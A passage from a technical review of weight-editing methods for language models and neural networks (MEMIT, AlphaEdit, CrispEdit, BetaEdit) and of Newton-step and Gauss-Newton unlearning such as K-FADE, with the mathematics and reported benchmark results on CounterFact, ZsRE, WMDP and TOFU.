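| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.00 |
| (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.58 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) | 0 |

A moderate step along R narrows the gap, but a large one widens it. The last row shows the request r obtained from the linear formula by solving J_ℓ→L r = R. MEMIT avoids this calculation, which would require a different Jacobian for every fact.

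The cosines for Llama3-8B-Instruct reported earlier are all positive, so the edits usually push in a helpful direction. However, the lowest is 0.34, an angle of 70 degrees, for edits at layer 4. Liu and colleagues attribute the positive values to training, which favours smooth and stable networks. Another, simpler reason applies to activations in the residual stream, which carries part of every shift unchanged to later layers.

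They then measured how much of the gap at layer 8 was left after each edit, as a fraction of the original gap:

| Method | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard spreading | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Requesting the whole gap at every layer | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Editing layer 8 only | – | – | – | – | 0.55 |
| Forward replay | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

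The angles explain the results at layer 4 quite well. If the gap has length 1 and the shift that arrives has length s and cosine c with the gap, the remaining gap has length √(1 − 2sc + s²). With c = 0.34, targeting a fifth of the gap should leave 0.95 and targeting all of it should leave 1.15, close to the measured 0.96 and 1.19. This calculation assumes that the edit produces exactly MEMIT's target shift and that the shift keeps its length as it passes up through the layers.

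But the changed direction can't explain all of the remaining gap. The formula is exact at layer 8, because the shift there has no further layers to pass through. Yet the edit at that layer only reduces the gap from 0.69 to 0.36, and editing layer 8 alone leaves 0.55, so about half of the gap remains in both cases. The likely cause is the least-squares fit, which has to compromise among the 2,000 new facts and the protected keys.

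### Forward replay

The last row of the table comes from Liu and colleagues' alternative method, which uses gradient descent to find the target at the first edited layer rather than the last. It then runs the model forward with that target in place and records the activations at the same token in layers 5 to 8 as the targets for those layers. Because these targets come from a real forward pass, they are consistent with one another and involve no linear approximation. Like MEMIT, the method needs only one gradient search per fact, and the extra pass through four layers takes very little computation.

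If the edit at layer 4 reached its target exactly and changed nothing at other tokens, the later layers would reach their targets without edits. In practice, the edit at layer 4 removes 63% of the gap at layer 8, and each later edit roughly halves what remains. Most of the editing therefore happens in the early layers, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. The figures of 0.03 and 0.36 are not perfectly comparable, because each is a fraction of that method's own original gap, and the two methods have different targets at layer 8.

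The outputs improved as well. Liu and colleagues inserted 2,000 facts in one batch, once with CounterFact and once with ZsRE, a set of factual questions. Efficacy below is the share of facts for which the model generated exactly the new answer, and generalisation is that share for rephrased prompts. Specificity is how often the model's top-ranked token stayed the same on unrelated prompts.

| Data | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
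|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Layer 8 only | 59.7% | 21.0% | 80.5% |
| CounterFact | Standard spreading | 94.3% | 48.0% | 77.5% |
| CounterFact | Forward replay | 99.8% | 61.0% | 82.7% |
| ZsRE | Layer 8 only | 67.2% | 59.0% | 43.3% |
| ZsRE | Standard spreading | 82.0% | 72.6% | 45.3% |
| ZsRE | Forward replay | 93.0% | 84.3% | 75.6% |

The model can evidently give the new answer before its activation reaches the target, because standard spreading left 36% of the gap on CounterFact and still achieved an efficacy of 94.3%. Closing the gap helped more with rephrased prompts, where there was more room for improvement.

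Forward replay's advantage may come largely from giving the first layer a proper target. An earlier method, BLUE, runs separate gradient searches for the first and last edited layers and edits only those two. It came close to forward replay on CounterFact, with an efficacy of 96.9%, generalisation of 60.1% and specificity of 81.0%, but was further behind on ZsRE. Its two searches also double the computation needed to find targets. The differences were smaller in GPT-J, where standard spreading already had an efficacy of 99.2% on CounterFact and BLUE generalised better than forward replay (69.2% against 65.7%).

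### Least squares on the Jacobian itself

ROME and MEMIT choose matrices for which the shift is simple to calculate. The same approach works for any set of weights if the weight Jacobian takes the place of the keys. Let J stack the Jacobians for all the inputs whose activations should change, let r stack the wanted changes, and let J₀ stack the Jacobians for the inputs to be preserved. The edit then minimises

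‖J Δθ − r‖² + λ‖J₀ Δθ‖² + γ‖Δθ‖²

The last term favours small edits and guarantees a unique solution:

Δθ = (JᵀJ + λJ₀ᵀJ₀ + γI)⁻¹ Jᵀr

For the output matrix of one MLP, the Jacobian for each input is kᵀ ⊗ I. With this Jacobian and γ = 0, the formula reduces to MEMIT's, which requires inverting a much smaller matrix. In one layer of Llama-3-8B, the matrix W_d has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, or about 59 million weights. The general formula would require inverting a matrix with about 59 million rows, while MEMIT's requires inverting one with 14,336.

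Unlike MEMIT's formula, the general formula is only as accurate as the linear approximation. Take the toy neuron h = (wx)² with w = 3 and x = 1, and suppose h should rise by 7, from 9 to 16. The derivative is 6, so with λ and γ at zero the formula gives Δw = 7/6, and h rises by 8.4, to 17.4. Recalculating the derivative at the new weight and solving again brings h to 16.03. For a wanted rise of only 0.61, the first solution is accurate to within 2%.

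*HypoLoop* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to correct scientific prediction models as new measurements arrive. The models predict quantities such as battery life, the solubility of molecules or distances in a photo. The vector r contains corrections to the model's outputs, so the method does not target hidden activations or edit facts. A plan made in advance specifies which weights may change, sometimes as few as 33, which keeps the matrix small enough to invert. The plan can also count some errors more heavily than others, such as overestimated distances if the model usually overestimates them.

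Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small multiple of the calculated edit reduces the error on the fitted measurements, unless the gradient of that error is zero. This is because the remainder shrinks faster than the predicted improvement as the edit gets smaller. The proof doesn't establish how small the edit has to be in practice, so the method tests each candidate edit by running the real model on held-out measurements and keeps the current weights if no candidate does well enough.

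Some variants of HypoLoop skip the linear approximation and train the selected weights through the real network. The closest comparison is between HL-LLM, which uses linear fits, and HL-Local, which doesn't, because both choose from the same initial pool of weights. HL-LLM scored better on 19 of 22 tasks when the language model DeepSeek made the plans, and on 17, with two ties, when Claude did. Linearisation therefore doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, although the nonlinear training may have been less well tuned. The choice of weights had a large effect. On a fluid-flow task, letting the plan switch to different weights, while keeping the number of editable weights constant, reduced the error by 59% with DeepSeek and 48% with Claude.

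## Why do edits disturb unrelated behaviour, and can the approximation prevent it?

Every input passes through the same weights, so an edit meant for one fact also shifts the activations on other inputs unless something prevents it. Some editing methods try to prevent any shift on a sample of inputs. Others allow shifts that barely change the model's predictions. With the second approach, 3,000 edits lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score on five benchmarks by less than one point, but a smaller Qwen model lost about four to seven points. Both approaches rely on quantities measured on the original model, which become less accurate as edits accumulate.

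### Keeping the activations fixed

An edit to an MLP's output matrix W changes the outputs for the preserved keys K₀ by ΔW K₀, so the strictest protection is to require

ΔW K₀ = 0

If W is the only edited matrix and K₀ includes every token position, the later layers receive exactly the same activations as before, so the model's predictions on these inputs can't change, however large the edit. For weights in general, the corresponding condition is J₀ Δθ = 0, but it removes only the first-order shift.

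*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) enforces the constraint by projection. The method estimates K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, calculates the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ and keeps those whose eigenvalue is zero. These span the null space, the set of directions orthogonal to every preserved key. The projector onto this space is P = ÛÛᵀ, where the columns of Û are the eigenvectors kept. Since PK₀ = 0, any edit of the form ΔW P leaves the preserved outputs unchanged.

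For example, if the preserved key is (1, 1), P has the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). P maps the edited key (1, 2) to (−0.5, 0.5), which is the top row found earlier for an edit that must not affect (1, 1).

The full AlphaEdit formula puts P into the closed-form edit:

ΔW = (M − WK)KᵀP (KKᵀP + K_pK_pᵀP + I)⁻¹

K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method also tries to protect, and the term I comes from a penalty on the size of the edit. After 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, efficacy was 98.9% for AlphaEdit and 65.7% for MEMIT. Specificity fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. Fang and colleagues also plotted hidden activations, which kept roughly their original distribution under AlphaEdit but not under the earlier methods.

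However, the projection may have little to do with this success. As Liu, Liu and Li (2026) note in *BetaEdit*, K₀K₀ᵀ usually has full rank, so the only edit that satisfies the constraint exactly is no edit at all. AlphaEdit gets round this by treating every eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero. (K₀ is also only a finite sample, which *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) gives as another reason why the projector is approximate.)

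Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, found that AlphaEdit's default projector P for Llama-3-8B-Instruct removes only the few dozen directions that exceed the threshold, of the 14,336 in the key space, so P is almost the identity matrix. Raising the penalty on the edit's size from 10⁻⁵ to 10 greatly improved the editing scores, while switching off the projector hardly changed them over most of the range of penalty strengths. AlphaEdit therefore seems to protect behaviour mainly by keeping edits small. A stricter threshold improved specificity but sharply reduced efficacy, probably because the directions it removed were also needed for the new facts.

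### Keeping only the predictions fixed

CrispEdit, which Ikram and colleagues introduced in February 2026, lets activations move if the predictions don't. Let f be the logits and ℓ the loss on a preserved example. Simply requiring a constant loss is awkward, because the loss has a first-order change that vanishes only at a minimum, and developers rarely train language models that far. CrispEdit instead limits a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the part of the change that is linear in the logits:

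D = ℓ(f_new) − ℓ(f_old) − ∇ℓ(f_old) · (f_new − f_old)

For the usual cross-entropy loss, D is the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. Expanding ℓ to second order and replacing f_new − f_old with the first-order formula J Δθ gives

D ≈ ½ (J Δθ)ᵀ H (J Δθ) = ½ Δθᵀ (JᵀHJ) Δθ

J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the weights, and H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. The average of JᵀHJ over the preserved examples is the Gauss-Newton matrix G, and the edit Δθ must keep ΔθᵀGΔθ below a small limit. The network's own curvature doesn't appear at this order because it is multiplied by the slope of D, which is zero at the original weights.

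Any edit that meets the activation constraint also meets the prediction constraint. If ΔW leaves the edited layer's output unchanged on every preserved input i, the later layers receive the same input as before, so J_i Δθ = 0. Then J_iᵀH_iJ_i Δθ is zero for every i, and the average of these terms, G Δθ, is also zero. The reverse is false. If the logits depend on the first entry of an activation but not on the second, an edit that changes only the second violates the activation constraint but meets the prediction constraint.

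The proof covers exact null spaces, but in practice both methods use thresholds, so neither necessarily allows every edit the other does. With its default threshold, AlphaEdit allows nearly every edit, so it is not the more cautious method, though it would be with an exact null space.

Allowing activations to change leaves more room for new facts, but protecting unrelated behaviour then depends on an approximation that is accurate only for small changes. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens and gives the right one a probability of 99.9%, a log-odds of about 7. H is then very small, so the example hardly restricts the edit. If an edit lowers the log-odds by 8, the quadratic formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.03. The true value is 1.3, because the probability of the right token has fallen to 27%.

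Another limit is that the constraint protects predictions only on the sampled text. An edit may shift activations in a direction that has no effect on later layers for that text but does affect them for other text. Steering vectors calculated from the old activations may also stop working.

### Curvature from two smaller matrices

For one output matrix in Llama-3-8B, with 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, G would have about 3.4 quadrillion entries. CrispEdit uses the same Kronecker-factored approximation, K-FAC, that Porrello and colleagues used for merging models. Let v be the vector that enters the matrix, and g the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to the matrix's output, for tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. Each token contributes vvᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ to G, and K-FAC averages the two factors separately:

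G ≈ A ⊗ S, where A = average of vvᵀ and S = average of ggᵀ

A and S together have about 222 million entries. The eigenvalues of A show how strongly the preserved text uses each input direction, and those of S show how strongly the predictions respond to each output direction. For an edit that connects one input direction to one output direction, the curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues. With two of each, it might look like this:

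| | Input eigenvalue 10 | Input eigenvalue 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output eigenvalue 5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Output eigenvalue 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

CrispEdit removes combinations, steepest first, until those removed account for a chosen share γ of the total curvature. With γ = 0.9, it would remove only the combination with curvature 50. A projection based on inputs alone would have to remove the whole first column, including the harmless combination with curvature 0.1.

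At each training step, the method takes the gradient Q of the editing loss and calculates

Q′ = U_out [(U_outᵀ Q U_in) ⊙ mask] U_inᵀ

where U_in and U_out contain the eigenvectors of A and S. The mask is 1 for allowed combinations and 0 for the rest, so nobody has to build the full projector. One weakness is that Ikram and colleagues train with Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately. If Adam acts after the projection, as their algorithm implies, the update can partly leave the allowed directions.

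FisherEdit uses a simpler approximation, the diagonal of a closely related matrix. It estimates each weight's importance as the average squared derivative of the loss and penalises changes to important weights more heavily, without forbidding changes in any direction. Yang and colleagues report that FisherEdit achieves a specificity of 75.7% on CounterFact with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 73.3% for AlphaEdit, at almost the same efficacy. They did not include CrispEdit in that comparison.

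### What CrispEdit preserved

Ikram and colleagues first tested the approximations on LeNet-5, an image classifier small enough that they could calculate the curvature exactly. They trained it on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing, while trying to preserve its accuracy on digits. Projections based on the Gauss-Newton matrix did nearly as well as those based on the exact second derivatives of the loss, and K-FAC came reasonably close. Projections based only on the layers' inputs did worse.

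They then made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct by training the MLP output matrices in layers 19 to 23. The edited model had to write its own answers, which another language model graded. (Many earlier tests supplied the beginning of the correct answer.) The last column averages scores for general knowledge, instruction following, truthfulness, science questions and maths:

| Method, ZsRE facts | Correct, question-and-answer format | Correct, bare question | Average of five benchmarks |
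|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.1% | 2.9% | 64.2% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 19.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 46.5% |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6% | 1.9% | 46.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 9.9% | 51.2% |
| LocBF-FT | 69.5% | 25.2% | 64.1% |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 63.8% |

Adam-NSCL projects each gradient onto the null space of the layer's inputs, and LocBF-FT fine-tunes one carefully chosen layer. CrispEdit's average score fell by 0.4 points on ZsRE, 0.8 on CounterFact and 0.1 on WikiBigEdit, a set of facts from Wikidata. Scores on individual tasks changed more. After the ZsRE edits, the science score fell by 3 points and the maths score rose by 2.5, but with 200 questions per task, changes of this size could be due to chance.

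The projection clearly contributed, because without it the same procedure is ordinary fine-tuning, which lost 13 points. Estimating the curvature from only 50 examples was enough to bring the average back to 63.3%. Protecting the model also made the edits more successful, since a model that has lost fluency can't state the new fact properly.

It is less clear that the prediction constraint is better than the activation constraint. AlphaEdit changes earlier layers and calculates its edits differently, so the constraint isn't the only difference. Adam-NSCL is a closer comparison, but it preserved less than ordinary fine-tuning. A stricter constraint should have preserved more, so Adam-NSCL's settings may have been poor.

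Results were also worse on Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, where CrispEdit lost an average of 6.7 points on ZsRE, 3.9 on CounterFact and 4.0 on WikiBigEdit. The model's instruction-following score fell from 48.3% to 32.8% after CrispEdit's ZsRE edits. LocBF-FT lost only 3.4 points on ZsRE, although fewer of its edits succeeded (71.4%, compared with 77.8% for CrispEdit). All these results concern outputs, so they don't show how far CrispEdit moved the hidden activations.

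### The argument from weak directions

Ren and colleagues argue that damage is hard to avoid because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. They collected the MLP outputs of several models on n = 100,000 pieces of web text, subtracted the mean and calculated the singular values σ_k. The typical size of the signal along direction u_k is σ_k/√n. For an edit that shifts the activation by Δh, they define the relative change as

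R_k = √n |u_k · Δh| / σ_k

An R_k of 1 means that the shift is as large as the normal signal in that direction. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they report:

| Layer | Largest σ | Smallest σ | Ratio | Effective number of directions, of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 194 | 0.0000034 | 57 million | 3,249 |
| 15 | 505 | 0.00012 | 4.2 million | 3,177 |
| 30 | 4,922 | 0.000039 | 128 million | 2,066 |
| 31 | 13,003 | 0.0031 | 4.3 million | 1,023 |

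At layer 30, a shift of 0.001 gives an R_k of about 0.00006 in the strongest direction and about 8,200 in the weakest. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, R_k at this layer was largest in the directions with the smallest singular values, as the argument predicts.

But this pattern follows largely from dividing by a small number, and would appear for almost any shift that isn't concentrated in the strong directions. Suppose an activation has a typical size of 10 in one direction and 0.001 in another, and an edit shifts both by 0.01. R_k is 0.001 in the first direction and 10 in the second. If the next layer adds the two entries, its result changes by 0.02 out of about 10, which hardly matters. If it first multiplies the second entry by 1,000, the result changes by about 10. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't assume weak directions are meaningful.

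Later layers also take the residual stream as input, not just the MLP output, and other layers may have added a much stronger signal to it in the same direction. A ratio calculated from the residual stream would be more relevant. S in the K-FAC approximation estimates how strongly the predictions respond to each direction.

In the single-edit measurements for MEMIT at layer 30, the mean R_k is 201, almost entirely because one direction has an R_k of 820,000. The others average between about 1 and 1.4. The smallest singular value at this layer would be indistinguishable from zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the extreme R_k may not be meaningful.

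An R_k of around 1 in nearly every direction is what we would expect from comparing activations on two unrelated inputs. The 2,000 strongest directions at layer 30 also appear to change completely after one AlphaEdit edit, return after the second, and change completely again after the fourth. Mismatched inputs in some runs would explain both findings, as well as the oddly similar shifts noted earlier for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, but this is only a guess.

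To connect R_k to lost abilities, Ren and colleagues correlated its median with editing performance as edits accumulated. The rank correlation with the share of successful edits was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME, but only −0.20 for AlphaEdit, which was not significant. The MEMIT and ROME correlations are weak evidence for the mechanism, because anything that grows with the number of edits would correlate with worsening performance.

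Edits can damage a model's other abilities. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ROME lowered average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks by 2.7 points after 10 edits and to nearly zero after 100. AlphaEdit's accuracy barely changed over 100 edits, although the two methods had the same mean R_k at layer 30 after one edit.

Ren and colleagues also compared editing with SCR, a method that looks up relevant facts and puts them in the prompt. After sequential ZsRE edits to the same DeepSeek model, SCR answered 90% of the edited questions correctly and AlphaEdit 46%. On questions that require reasoning from the new fact, SCR scored 45% and AlphaEdit 8%. SCR left behaviour on unrelated questions unchanged, but it makes each answer slower. These results are a good reason to prefer retrieval when the extra time is acceptable. They provide little evidence about weak directions, since SCR doesn't change any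 weights.

### Weak inputs and weak outputs

Null-space methods and the argument about R_k both involve weak directions, the former in the edited matrix's input space and the latter in its output space. In a rank-one edit ΔW = r kᵀ, null-space methods choose k from directions along which ordinary inputs have very small components. The argument about R_k concerns whether r points in a direction along which the layer's outputs normally vary little.

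An edit can therefore be safe even if r lies along the weakest output direction. If k is perpendicular to every ordinary input, the edit doesn't shift their activations, and R_k is zero in every direction. Choosing r from a strong output direction makes R_k small, but the edit can still act on unrelated inputs.

### What happens after thousands of edits

If every edit satisfied ΔW K₀ = 0 exactly, so would their sum, and a thousand edits to one matrix would do no more harm than one. With an approximate null space, each edit causes a small error. After 10,000 edits, the total error is 10,000 times that of one edit if the errors all point the same way, or about 100 times if their directions are random. Liu and colleagues measured ‖ΔW K₀‖ over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B and found that it kept growing under AlphaEdit, often exceeding MEMIT's.

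They then made up to 10,000 CounterFact edits, one at a time, with all three methods below also protecting earlier edits. Efficacy was:

| Model | Method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 99.3% | 87.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | BetaEdit | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 97.8% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
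| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
| GPT-J | BetaEdit | 98.8% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

BetaEdit keeps AlphaEdit's projection but restores the penalty on ΔW K₀, to limit the error that the projection lets through. It also adds the keys of past edits to the protected set and recalculates the projector every 1,000 edits. On Llama, dropping either the penalty or the projector updates reduced efficacy to zero by 5,000 edits. Specificity on Llama still fell considerably under BetaEdit, from 21.8% to 10.2% after 10,000 edits.

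These methods need the edited keys to be fairly different from one another. When Liu and colleagues edited at the prompt's last token, often a common word such as "is", efficacy on Llama fell to zero within 2,000 edits, even with past edits protected. It was still 95.6% when they edited at the subject's last token.

Errors also accumulate because the protected quantities go out of date. An edit at layer 4 changes the activations entering layer 5, so the keys measured there on the original model are no longer quite right. The Gauss-Newton matrix also changes, because both J and H depend on the weights. Ren and colleagues found that the ten strongest activation directions at layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed nearly the same through 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. Under ROME, the similarity fell from 0.97 after ten edits to 0.27 after 20, so an R_k calculated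 along the original directions would no longer be very informative.

Recalculating a null-space projector requires finding the eigenvectors of a matrix with 14,336 rows for each edited layer. With five layers and 10,000 edits, recalculating after every edit would take 50,000 of these calculations, while recalculating every 1,000 edits takes 50. BetaEdit's new projectors include the keys of recent edits, but the formula still uses K₀ from the original model. Updating K₀ would also require running the preserved text through the edited model.

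CrispEdit's sequential version calculates A and S for each batch of 100 edits and averages them with the earlier ones. It took 44 minutes for 3,000 ZsRE edits, versus 4 minutes for making them all at once, and its benchmark average was 63.5%. It still doesn't recalculate the original factors, whereas Ikram and colleagues, in their LeNet-5 test, recalculated the projector whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%. Since 50 to 100 examples gave good protection in Llama, collecting fresh statistics there should take fairly little compute.

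*LOKI* (2026) needs no stored activations because it restricts edits to input directions that W maps to zero. Llama-3-8B has at least 10,240 independent directions of this kind, because W has 14,336 inputs and only 4,096 outputs. The justification assumes that the activations have changed little since training. Even then, the theorem shows only that W maps a direction to zero if the training activations had no component along it. W can also map to zero directions along which they did have a component, and an edit there would still change W's output for those activations.

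Recalculating the constraints cannot undo earlier damage. The new statistics describe the edited model, so the next edit will preserve whatever that model now does, including its mistakes. Pulling the model back towards its original behaviour would require keeping the original activations or predictions and penalising the total distance from them.

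## How is the approximation used to make a model forget?

In a linear model, a short calculation gives the exact weights that training without the unwanted data would have produced. Some unlearning methods linearise neural networks so they can apply this calculation, and others use closed-form edits like those used to change facts. The best methods bring a language model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge close to chance with little effect on its other answers. But brief further training usually restores the knowledge, so these edits seem to hide it more often than they remove it.

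### Retraining as the ideal

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, called the forget set. Its behaviour should stay the same on the retain set, the data it is meant to keep. Ideally, the result is the model that would have come from training on the retain set alone. Retraining from scratch on the retain set always achieves this, but doing so for every request is far too expensive for a large language model.

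*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) separates approximate retraining from output suppression, because often nobody knows which training data taught a model something. Output suppression only aims to make unwanted outputs unlikely while changing other outputs as little as possible. A model that answers every question about a forgotten author with gibberish has suppressed the right answers, but it doesn't resemble a retrained model, which would probably give a fluent wrong answer.

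### Forgetting one number exactly

Suppose a model has a single weight c, and training fits it to the values y = 1, 1 and 4 by minimising ½Σ(c − y)². Training sets c to the mean of the values, which is 2, but would have set it to 1 without the 4.

We can move c from 2 to 1 without retraining. At c = 2, the slope of the loss on the two retained values is (2 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 2. The curvature is also 2, because each value contributes 1. Subtracting the slope divided by the curvature from c gives 2 − 2/2 = 1. This is a Newton step, and it is exact here because the slope of a quadratic loss changes at a constant rate.

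Using the curvature of all three values, which is 3, gives 2 − 2/3 = 1.33 instead. This is a first-order estimate of what happens as the 4 gradually loses its weight in the loss. It ignores that the other two values count for more as this happens.

For linear regression with any number of weights, the step is

w → w − H_r⁻¹ ∇L_r(w)

where ∇L_r is the gradient of the loss on the retain set and H_r is its curvature matrix. If training has converged, the gradients on the retain set and the forget set cancel, so one can use the forget set's gradient with the opposite sign. In the example, that gradient is 2 − 4 = −2.

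Linearising a network's outputs around starting weights θ₀ gives f(x; θ₀) + J(x)w, where J(x) is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights and w is the change in the weights. With squared loss, the training loss is again quadratic in w, and H_r is the sum of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over the retain set, plus a multiple of the identity matrix if training penalises large weights. The Newton step then gives exactly the weights that the linearised model would have had if trained without the forget set.

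That guarantee does not hold for the real network. If we fit the toy neuron h = w² to the same three values, h is 2 and w is 1.414. One step to remove the 4, using the sum of JᵀJ as the curvature, moves w to 1.061 and h to 1.125, so an eighth of the 4's influence remains. In large networks, training also rarely converges fully, and removing a few examples can lead it to a quite different minimum.

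### Scrubbing image classifiers

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, applied this idea to pretrained image classifiers, on the assumption that fine-tuning barely moves the weights. Let J_f and J_r contain the output Jacobians for the forget set and the retain set at the pretrained weights. Let v be the forget set's labels minus the predictions that the linearised model would make for them after training on the retain set alone. The edit is then

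Δθ = −P J_fᵀ (J_f P J_fᵀ)⁻¹ v

The projection P keeps only directions with no first-order effect on the retained outputs, so the edit leaves those outputs unchanged to first order. It changes the outputs for the forget set by −v, which moves them from the labels to what a model trained without those examples would predict. (The paper's formula has the wrong sign on the forget set's errors, which would reinforce the examples' effect instead of removing it.) The method is called tangent-kernel scrubbing because calculating the edit requires the neural tangent kernel between training examples.

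The linear approximation wasn't accurate enough by itself. The calculated weights were misaligned with the ones that training reached, so Golatkar and colleagues added a geometric correction. They also added random noise to the weights to cover what the approximation missed. More noise destroys more of the leftover information but makes the classifier less accurate.

The paper tests the method on 500 images, 25 of which the model had to forget. As the weights moved along the edit, the outputs for those 25 images came steadily closer to a retrained model's, while the outputs for the other images hardly changed. The paper calls these outputs "final activations", but they are class probabilities, not hidden activations. The memory needed grows with the square of the number of retained images, which ruled out larger tests.

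Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, got round the approximation error by putting the linearised model itself into use. They first trained an ordinary network on core data that nobody would ever ask to remove. They then held its weights fixed and trained a second set of weights, which enter the model only linearly, on the users' data. Setting the second set to zero forgets all users at once. To forget only some of them, one takes the Newton step, using Jacobian-vector products so that nobody has to store H_r. (One equation in the paper has the curvature of all the data, the choice that gives 1.33 in the example, but the others correctly use the retained data.)

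The method needed two or three passes over the data per request, compared with 50 for retraining. After ten requests that together removed 10% of the training images, the model was indistinguishable from a retrained one on the paper's tests, including one of how quickly it relearned the removed images. The method still needed some noise because it solves for the step only approximately. The guarantee also covers only the second set of weights, so it doesn't apply to a model already trained in the ordinary way.

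In 2023, Liu, Golatkar and Soatto applied the approach to vision transformers with their tangent transformers. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) still uses the partly linearised model for its experiments on neural networks.

### K-FADE

Language models are too large for these exact solutions, and developers want to keep the ordinary network. K-FADE, which McKinney and colleagues introduced in February 2026, raises the loss on the forget set while limiting the KL divergence between the old and new predictions on the retain set. It uses a linear approximation for the first and a quadratic one for the second:

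maximise gᵀΔθ subject to ΔθᵀGΔθ ≤ α²

Here g is the gradient of the forget set's loss and G is the Gauss-Newton matrix for the retain set. The solution is

Δθ = α G⁻¹g / √(gᵀG⁻¹g)

A constraint on the predictions for millions of tokens thus becomes a constraint on the weights. Suppose there are two weights, G is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and g is (1, 1). The Gauss-Newton step moves the second weight 100 times as far as the first. For the same estimated change in the retained predictions, it raises the forget set's loss five times as much as a plain gradient step does. CrispEdit uses the same kind of matrix but doesn't move the weights along the steepest directions at all, while K-FADE moves them in every direction, but less along the steep ones.

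K-FADE approximates G with Kronecker factors, as CrispEdit does. An optional extra pass over the data corrects the eigenvalues. Adding a small multiple of the identity keeps the inverse stable. McKinney and colleagues calculate G from the retain set only. They found that including the forget set increased the side effects.

For output suppression, the method replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with a margin loss, the log-odds against the unwanted token. If the model gives that token a probability of 99.9%, a small change in its logit changes the cross-entropy by only a thousandth of that amount, but changes the margin loss by the full amount. The margin loss's gradient therefore doesn't vanish on the outputs to which the model gives the highest probability.

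The first test used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. K-FADE took eight steps on the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, changing only MLP weights in layers 3 to 6. The comparison methods were RMU, which changes hidden activations, and ELM, which trains the model towards harmless answers on the forgotten topics. The last column is the average KL divergence per token on 30,000 everyday instructions:

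| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge | Fluency (out of 10) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

All three methods reduce accuracy about equally, to a little above the 25% expected from guessing, but K-FADE changes other outputs less. This is encouraging for the quadratic approximation, because the instructions were not in the data used to calculate G. One weakness is that K-FADE recalculates G before every step, so each step limits the change from the current model, not the original. The largest side effects were on cell biology, virology and genetics, where the edited model sometimes produced gibberish.

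The second test, TOFU, comes closer to the ideal of retraining. It uses a model fine-tuned on questions and answers about invented authors, so researchers can repeat the fine-tuning without some of them and compare. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the unlearned and retrained models' preferences for correct over incorrect answers. A value near 1 means that the test found no difference. K-FADE took a single step on Llama-2-7B to forget 10% of the authors. SimNPO trains the model to avoid the forgotten answers, and SOUL uses a diagonal curvature matrix:

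| Method | Forget quality | Overall utility | Word overlap with correct answers, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| SOUL | below 0.001 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

K-FADE did much better than the others on forget quality. But the retrained model still answers questions about the retained authors almost word for word, and the K-FADE model doesn't. When asked about the genre of a forgotten author, in the test that forgot 5% of the authors, the retrained model named a wrong genre and the K-FADE model repeated variations of the author's name. Forget quality measures similarity in only one statistic, so a model can score high on it and still behave very differently from the retrained model.

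Calculating the full curvature took about as long as repeating the fine-tuning, though using smaller samples or plain Kronecker factors was faster. Diagonal curvature was much worse at balancing forgetting against side effects.

Brief fine-tuning restored nearly all of the WMDP biology score, whichever method had lowered it. K-FADE resisted training on unrelated text somewhat better than the others, but not training on related documents. However, a developer can store the update and add it to a fine-tuned model:

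θ_fine-tuned + (θ_unlearned − θ_original)

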